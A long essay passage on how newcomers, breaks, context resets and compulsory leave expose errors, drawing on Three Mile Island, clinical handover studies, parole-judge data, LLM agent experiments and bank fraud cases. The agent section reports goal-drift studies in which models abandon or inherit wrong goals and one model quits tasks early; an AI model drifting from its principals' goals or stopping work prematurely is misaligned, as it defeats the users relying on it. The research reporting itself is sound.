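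Once the pressure was rising, Mehler expected no more problems with the pressurizer. He planned to go into the reactor building with a colleague and release the steam from the hot legs by hand. He did not discuss turning the emergency pumps back up, because there were no radiation alarms yet and he didn't realise how much water was missing. The alarms came at about 6:45 and made it impossible to go in. By then as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The operators did not restore the full emergency flow until about 7:20, and then only for 18 minutes.

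Mehler corrected the crew's mistake about the valve by closing it, which stopped the leak. But he shared their mistake about the water, and the damage to the core continued.

There is also some doubt about whose idea it was to close the block valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the incoming shift suggested it, which supports Mehler's account. But he also testified that the operators closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, recalled asking during a conference call shortly after six whether anyone had shut the valve. Someone checked and reported that it was shut. His question may have prompted the decision or coincided with it. Rogers, like Mehler, had not been in the control room at four o'clock, so the original crew found the answer unaided only in Frederick's second version.

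### Crews in simulators

One accident can't show whether newcomers usually make this kind of difference. In a simulator, researchers choose the fault, so they know throughout whether a crew's diagnosis is right and can see what makes the crew change it. Woods and Hollnagel recall in *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work* that, within a year of Three Mile Island, a research team was watching nuclear operators handle faults in a full-scale training simulator.

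Woods and his colleagues compared cases in which operators revised a wrong assessment with cases in which they didn't. They found that someone with a fresh point of view was usually needed to free a person or a whole team from a fixation. The finding about teams matters because control rooms already have several people in them. Four men dealt with the first part of the accident at Three Mile Island. They could have questioned one another, but they had all watched the same events in the same order and trained for the same job at the same company.

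This finding covers only cases in which people escaped a fixation, so it doesn't show how often newcomers succeed. Newcomers could be behind most escapes and still fail most of the time. Kunder's arrival would count as one of the failures. Estimating how much a newcomer helps would also require counting the arrivals that changed nothing.

### Errors that relief anaesthetists found and caused

In 1982 Cooper and colleagues reviewed 1,089 reports of preventable errors and equipment failures in anaesthesia. According to the *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies*, the person taking over discovered and corrected an error in 28 incidents, while the change of anaesthetist was linked to an error in 10.

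The ratio probably overstates the benefit of relief, because Cooper's group collected incidents by asking people to remember them. For instance, *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) reports more than 1,000 incidents gathered from interviews with 139 anaesthetists, residents and nurse anaesthetists. People are likely to remember a mistake they caught on taking over from a colleague. If the colleague forgot to mention an allergy and the patient had trouble an hour later, they may never connect the two. If both of them missed an error, neither could report it.

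The ratio also depends on the hospital. In an earlier study, from 1978, Cooper's group interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and collected 359 preventable incidents. A footnote gave preliminary results from a second hospital, which were similar in most respects but strikingly different on relief. Changes of personnel there had caused as many incidents as they had exposed. The researchers thought the two hospitals differed in how anaesthetists handed over responsibility, and concluded that relief may be good practice only when anaesthetists carefully transfer both information and authority.

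Many of the errors in the 1978 interviews had little to do with fixation. Human error accounted for 82% of the incidents, and common errors included disconnected breathing circuits, accidental changes in gas flow and syringe mix-ups. An anaesthetist who checks the equipment before taking over could find a loose connection or a wrong gas setting without rethinking the case. Cooper's 28 discoveries are therefore good evidence that a newcomer's check catches errors, but weaker evidence that newcomers overturn wrong explanations.

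### Diagnoses that changed when the doctor did

Astik and colleagues studied wrong explanations more directly, in a letter in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. AJMC's *Lower Diagnostic Error Rates Found Among Hospitalized Patients During Care Transitions* describes their method. At Northwestern University's teaching hospital in Chicago, hospitalists (doctors who treat only patients staying in hospital) work seven days and then hand over by telephone. Between April 2019 and August 2021, the researchers sent each incoming doctor a questionnaire on the second day of their week. It asked whether any diagnoses had changed for one or two randomly chosen patients admitted two to five days before the change of doctor.

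The doctors completed 621 of 641 questionnaires, covering 1,011 patients. They had changed the diagnosis for 184 patients, or 18%. A diagnosis can change without the old one having been a mistake, because illnesses develop and test results arrive, so two other doctors independently reviewed each case using a standard set of questions. The reviewers concluded that 59 patients had experienced a diagnostic error, which is 5.8% of all the patients and about a third of those whose diagnosis changed.

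The reviewers identified 68 causes for the 59 errors. In 34 of these causes, the earlier doctor had missed information that was already in the electronic record. The rest were failures to order a test, consult a specialist or consider a diagnosis, and missed signs on examination. So in many cases the incoming doctor could find the problem without a new test, by reading the same record that the outgoing doctor had. This also suggests a limit to how much a better telephone call could help, since the outgoing doctor could not pass on something he had never noticed.

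Most of the errors did no harm. Ten harmed the patient, and another probably contributed to a death. Doctors most often missed infections, followed by heart and circulatory disease.

The first doctor would surely have corrected some of these errors by the second day of the new week, but the study can't show how many because it had no comparison group of patients who kept the same doctor. The questionnaire may also have led doctors to look harder than usual at the patients it named. If so, the result is a better guide to what happens when someone asks a newcomer to reconsider a case than to an ordinary change of doctor.

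Astik's group considers 5.8% a more accurate estimate of diagnostic error than the higher figures from earlier studies. Those studies started from patients who had died or gone to intensive care, and reviewers who know that a patient died may judge the earlier decisions more harshly. That criticism is fair, but the new method is biased in the other direction because it counts an error only if the incoming doctor noticed it. If the newcomer accepted a wrong diagnosis, the questionnaire recorded no change and nobody reviewed the case. The 59 errors found therefore exclude an unknown number that both doctors missed.

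### A second doctor at night

If newcomers find errors that matter, their patients should do better. In favour of fresh judgement, Perez D'Empaire and Amaral cite *Nighttime Cross-Coverage Is Associated with Decreased Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (Amaral, Barros and colleagues, 2014), which followed 629 consecutive admissions of at least 48 hours to intensive care in a teaching hospital. On some nights the fellow on duty (a doctor in advanced specialist training) was cross-covering, which means looking after patients normally in another fellow's care.

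Each day of cross-coverage was associated with 23% lower odds of dying in intensive care. Night-time decisions were nearly twice as common under covering fellows, at 19.3% compared with 10.4%. Their patients also received more pain relief, equivalent to about 10 extra micrograms of the opioid fentanyl an hour, and 465 millilitres more blood in transfusions. Amaral and his co-authors suggest that the covering fellow's second look at the patient may have made up for errors in the first doctor's thinking.

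Other explanations also fit the figures. A doctor who sees a patient for the first time at night may notice that he is in pain or losing blood, but she may also give more painkillers because she doesn't know what is normal for him. The study shows that covering fellows intervened more often, but not how many of those interventions corrected a mistake.

The effect on mortality is suspiciously large. If each day of cross-coverage cut the odds of death by 23%, three days would cut them by more than half (0.77³ is about 0.46), which is a lot to expect from changing who is on duty at night. The confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 1% reduction, so the data are also compatible with almost no benefit. The result is more credible if the rota decided which nights were cross-covered, as it presumably did, because then the sickest patients would not have been more likely to keep their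 usual doctor. The study gives good reason to doubt that cross-coverage does serious harm, but the finding that it saves lives needs repeating in other hospitals.

A more recent study, *When More May Be Better* (Berlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar claim on much weaker evidence. It examined 87 infants at one Wisconsin hospital who were born with gastroschisis, a defect that leaves the bowel outside the body. Infants who had more handovers per day went home sooner, and the researchers propose that handovers helped doctors recognise complications earlier.

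The correlation was −0.28, so handovers per day accounted for only about 8% of the variation in length of stay. Even that may be an artefact of the arithmetic, because handovers per day is the number of handovers divided by the length of stay. If two infants each have 20 handovers, but one stays 20 days and the other 40, the one who goes home sooner has twice as many handovers per day. Berlin and colleagues also counted how many different doctors each infant had, and that number tends to level off during a long stay as the same doctors come back on duty.

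The researchers adjusted for complications and the condition of the bowel, but this doesn't remove the built-in link. They also excluded four infants who died and 36 with incomplete records, most of whom had moved to other hospitals, and they didn't know what doctors said at the handovers. The correlation would look much the same even if none of the handovers had exposed an error.

### When the newcomer misses it too

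Newcomers are better placed to notice errors when they don't share the first person's explanation, but a briefing usually begins with that explanation. An incoming doctor who hears "the pneumonia in bed four" has a diagnosis before seeing the chart, and may then interpret the patient's swollen leg just as his colleague did.

If two doctors, working alone, would each misdiagnose one patient in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about one patient in 25, or 4%. If the second doctor instead accepted the first one's diagnosis half the time without thinking it through, both would be wrong about 12% of patients (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)), three times as many. The real figure could be higher, because two doctors who know the same medicine tend to find the same cases difficult. Misleading early signs of an illness can also mislead a newcomer who reads about them on the third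 day.

*Behind Human Error* describes a case in which a second doctor missed the same problem as the first. An elderly patient with diabetes and heart failure came to an emergency department with a blood clot in one arm. The doctors there gave a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. They did not realize that the patient's high blood sugar was also causing heavy fluid loss and that the circulation already held too little fluid as a result.

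A different doctor took charge of the anaesthetic in the operating theatre and apparently believed that the patient had too much fluid in the circulation. The patient's blood pressure was very high, at 210/120, so the anaesthetist gave drugs to lower it. Within ten minutes of the second drug, the systolic pressure had fallen to 90, probably because there was so little fluid in the circulation. The patient had a heart attack that day, before or during the operation, but survived.

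Other anaesthetists who reviewed the case soon afterwards thought the blood sugar, the diuretic and the heavy flow of urine should have prompted questions about fluid. But they had time to think and knew something had gone wrong. The anaesthetist in the theatre was just as new to the patient but was busy with low oxygen, high blood pressure and an urgent operation.

That anaesthetist may well have known everything needed to work out the problem. Psychologists call knowledge inert when a person has it but doesn't think of it when it is needed. Woods and Cook note that people involved in accidents often recognise afterwards the importance of a fact they knew all along. A newcomer is less committed to the old explanation, but still has to think of a better one.

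This may be part of the difference between Kunder and Mehler. Both saw a full pressurizer and low pressure, and both found the combination strange. Mehler had heard about steam in the hot legs on another shift, and he came up with two possible causes that he could check. But Michael Ross, a supervisor who was already in the room, also knew there was steam in the pipes, by Mehler's account. Evidently it was not enough to know about the steam; someone also had to ask where the pressure was escaping.

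Organisations can protect a newcomer's independence to some extent. *Behind Human Error* suggests adding someone with a different background, asking one person to criticise the group's assessment, or having some team members form their views separately from the rest. At a handover, the incoming doctor could read the chart and write down a diagnosis before hearing his colleague's, and a second AI model reviewing an agent's work could take the same precaution. But the newcomer still needs the rest of the briefing. The night operators at Piper Alpha had no attachment to the day shift's view of the pump, but they did not know that its relief valve was missing.

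## What breaks do for people and what a pause can do for an agent

Often no newcomer is available, and the person who did the work has to recheck it. A break may still help. Suppose an accounts clerk spends the morning trying to reconcile two totals that should match, then goes to lunch. She may come back more alert and notice a wrong digit she had missed three times, or she may have a different idea of where to look. A colleague could also open the spreadsheet while she is out and find the error.

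These benefits have different causes. Alertness comes from rest, and a different idea seems to come from time away from the problem. The colleague needs only the file and a reason to open it. An AI agent doesn't need a lunch break, but the software that runs it can interrupt it in ways that resemble a break, and those interruptions may bring only some of the benefits.

### Rest and accidents

Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, examined three years of accident records from a large engineering company. The risk of an accident was 2.08 times as high in the last half-hour of two hours' continuous work as in the first (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). After a break it fell almost to its starting level, whether the break lasted 10, 15 or 45 minutes. The same thing happened in each of the shift's three two-hour work periods, so the breaks seem to have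 stopped the risk from building up over the day.

Some of the same researchers did not find this steady rise elsewhere. In *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk*, Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues (2006) analysed 4,645 injuries at another engineering company and interviews with 407 people who had hurt their hands in many kinds of job. In both groups, risk rose between the first and second half-hours of work and then mostly levelled off. They suspect the first factory was unusual because machines set the pace there and workers had little control over what they did.

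If the later pattern is more typical, a break lowers risk for about half an hour. The reason for the dip is also uncertain. The dip was the same on morning, afternoon and night shifts, which counts against sleepiness as the cause, and people may do less in their first few minutes back. But production stopped during every break at the second company, so the benefit, whatever it was, came from stopping and not from a relief worker spotting mistakes.

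Air traffic control has rules based on this benefit. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021) describes an accepted way to manage fatigue. It says controllers should work for no more than two hours without a break and have at least 30 minutes off. Where traffic is light and intermittent, the limit is four hours, with an hour off. For a controller who starts before six in the morning, the limit is an hour and a half.

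Aircraft keep flying while a controller rests, so somebody else has to take the position. In one of the authority's staffing examples, an airport with two positions needs six controllers a day, two of them for relief. Each break involves two handovers, one when the relief controller takes over and another when the first controller returns, and information may be lost in either.

In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the controllers' union to set minimum lengths for rest breaks and to let controllers nap during them when staffing and workload allow. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) amends its standing order to carry out the agreement. The permission to nap makes sense only as a way to restore attention, because a sleeping controller isn't explaining or reviewing anything.

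### Coming back to a problem

Psychologists call it incubation when someone sets an unsolved problem aside and returns to it later. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations, although some of the studies had found no effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size puts the average person who took a break ahead of about 63% of those who didn't. The gain was about twice as large on tasks that require many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick.

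People gained more from a break when they had worked on the problem longer beforehand. Demanding work during the break reduced the gain. But on word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest, so recovery from tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

This is decent evidence that the clerk might return with a better idea, but weaker evidence about fixation. People in incubation experiments know that they haven't solved the puzzle, just as the clerk knows that her totals don't match. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia thinks the problem is solved, so she could go home for two nights and still believe it's pneumonia when she returns.

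### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for breaks comes from parole hearings, and it is weaker than it looks. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then defaulted to refusing, which left things as they were.

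This explanation works only if strong and weak cases came up in no particular order. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, the lawyers waited where they couldn't see the hearings, and the judge decided when to stop without knowing the details of the next case.

People involved in the hearings gave Weinshall-Margel and Shapard a different account in interviews, which Glöckner (2016) summarises in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer.

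But lawyers can't explain the whole decline. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer had gone first, the success rate would have fallen only from 35% to 15%. Danziger's group replied that the decline remained after they allowed for lawyers, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was as steep.

Glöckner showed that a similar pattern could arise even if the cases came in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants lunch may put off a case that looks long, and long cases are more often the ones that succeed. With five minutes left in Glöckner's simulation, only 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. About 36% of all rulings were favourable, so favourable cases would make up only 13% of those short enough to hear:

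(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The postponed case then opens the next session, which makes success rates jump after the meal. Glöckner's simulated judge never gets tired or hungry.

The simulation assumes that a judge can guess roughly how long the next case will take, so it doesn't prove that the real judges were unaffected by tiredness. Without that assumption the pattern vanished, and it came back only when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and made consecutive rulings slightly correlated. Still, a fall from 65% to almost nothing is implausibly large for an effect of tiredness on experienced judges, and at least part of it probably came from the choice of when to hear each case.

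Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested the same idea on calls to Sweden's medical advice line. The calls reach the nurses on duty more or less at random, so nobody could arrange the cases. The researchers predicted in advance that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent and would more often choose their own most common rating. They compared calls before and after breaks, and nurses who had worked all morning with those just starting an afternoon shift. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

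That result makes a large general effect unlikely, but the question is still open. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports that fatigue worsened the decisions of credit officers at a bank where an electronic system set the order of cases.

Anyone who compares an agent's error rates before and after a pause could make the parole mistake. If the agent pauses whenever it finishes part of a job, the errors before the pause come from the end of one part and the errors after it come from the start of the next, where the work may be easier.

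### What changes as an agent works

A language model doesn't tire. The numbers it learned in training stay fixed throughout a run, so it would handle the same text equally well at the first step and the thousandth. But each step adds to the context, so the model never gets the same text twice.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the effect on a job in which every step was easy. Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead.

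In 20 runs the model never lost count, and its copying and addition changed little. But the chance of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, even though the context window was never more than 60% full.

Part of this rise occurred because the harder cases came later, which may also explain the parole pattern. A code can't reappear after a gap of 300 records until the model has processed 300 records. For gaps of 5 and 40, which occurred in both halves, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early. However, it reported duplicates that didn't exist 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. By then the context was longer and held more codes to confuse, and the experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

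Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer mistakes about duplicates, and the leading models are far more capable than any of them, so the exact rates won't carry over. The general finding has more support. Serval cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that length alone lowered performance, even when the extra text was blank space. Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in a model's history made further mistakes more likely, although this effect disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

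At about the hundredth record, Serval also changed the count in the model's own history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number without correcting it. When he put the correct count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps every time. Waiting would not have corrected the count, because the wrong number would have stayed in the history.

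### Drift within a run

Unlike a miscount, drift changes the purpose of the job. It is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its original goal or limits. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the agent's overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to return to the original goal by buying low-emission shares and selling the others.

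The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. If an agent would normally put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares but put in only 60% after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.2. They scored failure to sell the old shares separately.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 of its runs, including some with a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but it did not always sell enough of the old ones. In general, the models drifted more by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them.

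To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. The agents seem to have copied whatever behavior appeared in their history. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

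Newer models do much better on this kind of test, but they can still drift when they continue another model's work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 the goal of maximising profit and sent them emails and news that favoured cutting emissions. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its entire history in their context, and several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the different versions of the test. In one version, most of the models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares GPT-4o mini had bought.

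A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Nobody told the models about the change, so a model could have taken 15 steps of profit-seeking as better evidence of what the user wanted.

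These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, where goals rarely conflict so completely and emails don't all push toward the same goal. Developers have since replaced the models. But if drift comes from copying the history, removing the history should reduce it, though neither group tested that.

### Restarting with a clean window

A context reset removes the history. The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop of model and tools, ends the session and starts another with an empty context window. It then gives the new session the standing instructions, access to the files and usually some notes from the old session. Compaction instead continues the same session from a summary of its history.

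Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case in which resets helped one model but not another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic added resets to the harness so that a long task would continue in a new window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not end tasks early in the same harness, so the resets had become "dead weight".

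Anthropic gives no figures, so it isn't clear how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped too soon or how much work the resets saved. The comparison does suggest that the resets corrected a habit of one model, and that long runs don't cause that habit in every model. A two-hour limit for air traffic controllers can stay in force for decades because people's need for rest hardly changes, but a rule in a harness may stop being useful with the next model, so someone has to keep testing it.

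Anthropic concluded only that Opus 4.5 no longer needed resets to keep it from finishing early. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model's recall was as good late in a run as at the start, or whether the resets reduced drift. Resets can also do harm, because they discard details and it is hard to predict which ones later steps will need.

The goal must also survive the reset. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent whose plan was stored in a separate program. When he switched that program off, the agent was never shown the plan, which the software worked out in the background for comparison, and it departed from the plan at essentially every step. The result mainly illustrates that a model has to be given a plan to follow it. It also rests on two usable runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level.

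### What a reset can replace

A reset is most like the restored attention the clerk might get from lunch. It removes the text that interferes with recall, and the effect is immediate. A pause alone doesn't do this. If the harness stops an agent for an hour and then continues with the same history, the model receives exactly the text it would have received an hour earlier. A reset helps less if the model handles long contexts well, and the gain may then not be worth the lost information.

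A reset is a poorer substitute for coming back with a different idea. The clerk remembers the morning's work when she returns, and in the incubation studies people gained more from a break when they had done more work beforehand. A new session keeps only what is in the files and notes. If the notes contain a wrong conclusion, the new session may carry on from it, as the models did with Serval's false count and GPT-4o mini's portfolio, although those experiments left the full history in place and a line in a note may have less influence. If the notes leave the conclusion out, the same model will examine the same evidence and may well repeat the mistake, although its answers vary somewhat between attempts.

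A reset does not lead anyone else to look at the work. The harness can do it in moments, and the user may never know it happened. It does offer a convenient time for a review, after the old session has written its notes and before the new one acts on them, but somebody has to hold the new session back and read the notes. A pause can work just as well for this. It changes nothing for the model, but it stops the agent from acting while a person reads the log, and the agent keeps its whole history in case the reviewer has questions.

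## Compulsory leave as a way to expose hidden fraud

A pause gives a reviewer time to read the log, but that helps little if the worker has falsified it. A bookkeeper who steals from her employer often keeps the records that would reveal the theft, so she can make them look correct whenever an auditor visits. Banks deal with this through compulsory leave, a required absence during which the employee cannot act and someone else does the job. The stand-in can expose a fraud without being cleverer than the bookkeeper, because many frauds become visible when nobody is maintaining them.

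### Why many frauds need upkeep

Suppose a clerk who records customers' payments pockets $1,000 that Mr Adams paid on Monday. Adams's account still shows the debt, so he will eventually get a reminder and complain. To prevent this, the clerk credits him with the $1,000 that Mrs Brown pays on Thursday. This leaves Brown's account wrong, and the clerk needs another customer's payment to correct it. Accountants call this lapping. The clerk stole only once, but she has to handle every payment after that, and she has to answer the telephone herself in case a reminder goes out before she has credited the customer's account.

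The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and examines many of them. The warning signs in its *Bank Fraud and Insider Abuse* (2025) include a version of lapping with loans, in which a bank sells a share in one loan at about the time a share it sold earlier falls due. Examiners also look for insiders who settle auditors' queries about loan balances themselves, make payments on other borrowers' loans, or insist on handling certain overdue accounts as a special favour. Some of this may be innocent, but a replacement would have to do all of it while the insider was away, and might question why it was necessary.

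The 2004 edition of *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter in the FDIC's manual for examiners, says that an embezzler who takes a substantial sum usually has to be at work constantly to alter records, answer questions from customers and colleagues, and otherwise avoid detection.

### A false entry that lasts five working days

The length of leave needed depends on how often the fraud needs attention. For example, a clerk who has stolen $40,000 might cover the gap with a false entry for an incoming transfer from another bank. The software lists any transfer that has not arrived after five working days, so she cancels each entry before it is listed and makes a new one. She makes the most recent entry on the Friday afternoon before her leave.

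| Her absence | What happens to the false entry | Working days on which a stand-in could see it on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three days, Monday to Wednesday | It is still good when she returns on Thursday | 0 |
| One week | It runs out on Friday night, and she replaces it first thing on Monday | 0 |
| Two weeks, without access | It appears on the list on the second Monday | 5 |
| Two weeks, with remote access | She replaces it from home on the first Friday | 0 |

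If a false entry lasts k working days before it needs attention and the leave lasts L working days, the stand-in has L − k days to notice it, or none if k is at least L. Two weeks of leave is ten working days, which is plenty for a five-day entry but useless against one that needs attention once a month.

This assumes that she knows when she is leaving and can make a new entry just before. If she fell ill without warning, even three days might be enough. If she replaced each entry only at the last moment, the current one would have between one and five days left on any morning. It would reach the list during a three-day absence if it had one or two days left, which would be the case two times in five. A careful thief could avoid this risk by replacing the entry every evening, but she would then be making more false entries for somebody to notice.

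The table also applies only if a stand-in reads the list. If nobody covers the post, the overdue transfer sits there for five days and the clerk clears it when she gets back. The result is the same if the stand-in phones her about it and she tells him to cancel the entry and put in a new one, because he is then doing the upkeep for her.

### What American bank regulators expect

In December 1996, after illegal trading had caused large losses, the US Federal Reserve sent the banks it supervises a letter (SR 96-37) reminding them to require absences from sensitive posts, which it called a basic tenet of internal control. Under the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), each bank should first identify those posts. They include those held by anyone who can carry out transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and by anyone who can influence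 those people. Trading and wire transfers deserve particular attention, especially where the same staff also reconcile the accounts.

People in these posts should be away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must always be long enough for every pending transaction to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions the absent person is responsible for. This condition matters more than the two weeks because it ties the length of the leave to how long a transaction takes to clear. In the example above, k would set the minimum.

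The Federal Reserve also closes the gaps shown in the table by requiring banks to cut off the absent employee's remote access to systems and records for the whole absence, and to stop colleagues from carrying out that employee's instructions. It considers it most important that another employee process the absent person's daily work, because this reveals unusual activity.

The guidance lets a bank move people to other assignments instead of sending them on leave, and a small bank that would struggle to cover a two-week absence can rotate its staff continuously. Managers can also grant waivers if they document them and tell the internal auditors who has one and why. The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

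American banks were familiar with the practice before 1996. In California DFPI's *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a reply to a letter, the state's banking regulator explained that no state law or regulation explicitly required a two-week absence. But it considered the absence sound practice and told its examiners to report banks that did not comply. Ignoring the policy could lead to regulatory action.

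The 2004 edition of the FDIC manual went further than the Federal Reserve by recommending two uninterrupted weeks of leave for all officers and employees, not just those in sensitive posts. It also warned that the benefit may be "substantially, if not totally, eroded" if nobody takes over the absent person's duties. During ordinary holidays, colleagues often deal with urgent work and leave the rest until the person returns, so a bank could have a perfect record of two-week absences and still learn nothing from them. If a bank did not follow the two-week policy, examiners were to encourage its directors to review and approve the exceptions each year and to put other controls in place.

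### Rita Crundwell's mail

Dixon is a city of about 16,000 people in Illinois. Rita Crundwell, its comptroller, handled all of its finances from 1983 until her arrest in April 2012. In December 1990, according to the US Department of Justice, she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. Over the next two decades she moved city money into it and spent the money on herself. She admitted in her plea agreement, for example, that in September 2009 she wrote a cheque for $225,000 from the account to her horse-breeding business.

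Crundwell stole more than $50 million in all, or roughly $150 a year per resident. The city noticed it was short of money, but she blamed the State of Illinois for paying late.

The bank mailed statements for the secret account to the city, and any colleague who opened one would learn that the account existed, so Crundwell collected the city's mail herself. The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that when she went on vacation, she asked a relative to collect the mail and set aside anything addressed to her, including those statements.

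Crundwell did take vacations, but they did not expose her as long as someone else intercepted the mail. During one absence, the employee filling in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements. WQAD, a local television station, reported that the employee found the account among them and told the mayor, who had never heard of it. Prosecutors said the scheme was discovered only because of this, according to the Times Colonist. Crundwell pleaded guilty to wire fraud in November 2012.

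Crundwell's earlier holidays had evidently not exposed the fraud, although people often tell this story as an argument for making employees take holidays. The request for every statement bypassed the sorted mail, and someone could have made it at any time in twenty years, even with Crundwell at her desk. Her absence helped because it gave another employee a reason to make the request, and because she was not there to offer to fetch the statements herself.

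The city might have caught Crundwell much sooner through separation of duties, which means that nobody can both carry out and approve the same action in a sensitive process. If a second person had routinely received the bank statements, she could not have hidden an account by collecting the post. Compulsory leave has a similar effect for two weeks a year, because a stand-in does the absent person's work. It is most valuable in a small office where one person does everything, but a stand-in is also hardest to find there.

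### Jérôme Kerviel and the leave he avoided

Hiding a fraud can take far more work than sorting a mailbag for a few minutes a day, as it did for Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale. His job was to trade a type of warrant and hedge the bank's risk, but he secretly bet on which way share indices would move. By 18 January 2008 his bets came to €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profit he had secretly made the year before.

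Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, explains how he concealed them. He entered fictitious trades that offset his real ones, so the bank's systems showed little overall risk. A fictitious trade had no counterparty, so he had to cancel it before anyone tried to confirm or settle it, and then enter another. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades but could not be sure they had found them all.

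He also had to hide his profits. Traders' assistants could adjust the recorded value of a position to correct errors in the pricing models, and so could Kerviel. The bank checked these adjustments only at the end of the month. On 7 November 2007 he entered one that hid €345 million. The next day he cancelled it and entered another for €528 million, which also lasted a day. If colleagues asked about an oddity, he invented an explanation, and seven times he supported one with forged emails.

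A person with this much to maintain cannot easily go on holiday. One of Kerviel's managers formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times, twice during 2007 and twice in annual appraisals. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death. The manager accepted this explanation, and nothing changed.

Two weeks away would probably have exposed him, but he might have been able to plan around it. Some of his fictitious trades had a settlement date about 30 days after the trade date, and the bank sought confirmation only about five days before settlement. If he had entered a batch of these on his last evening before leave, the bank would not have sought confirmation for about 25 days, and he would have been back by then. The Federal Reserve's condition that all pending transactions must clear would have kept him away for closer to a month.

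Other parts of the concealment would have failed sooner. Staff queried trades that had no named counterparty, and a stand-in managing the portfolio would have needed to know its largest positions. But the stand-in could have asked Kerviel's assistant for help, and the assistant had himself entered nearly 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected him of complicity but could not question him, and they left the matter to the courts.

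A routine calculation exposed the fraud. On 8 January 2008 the bank's accountants received a copy of the trading data so that they could work out how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. The copy contained eight fictitious trades. Other colleagues had already queried these trades, and they considered the problem solved after Kerviel cancelled them on the evening of 9 January.

But the accountants were still working from the copy. On 15 January their first results showed an enormous exposure to a single counterparty. Over the next three days Kerviel gave them several unclear explanations, then named a different counterparty and produced forged emails to match. The bank called that counterparty on the Saturday and learned that the trades did not exist. Kerviel was at work the whole time, but the copy had much the same effect as an absence because it let other people examine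 records that he could no longer alter.

The inspectors had examined their own employer, which had an interest in showing that Kerviel deceived his managers. According to Mediapart, a French news site, Kerviel admitted the fictitious positions but insisted that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. If he was right, a leave rule would have done little good, because the people responsible for enforcing it would have known what a stand-in was likely to find.

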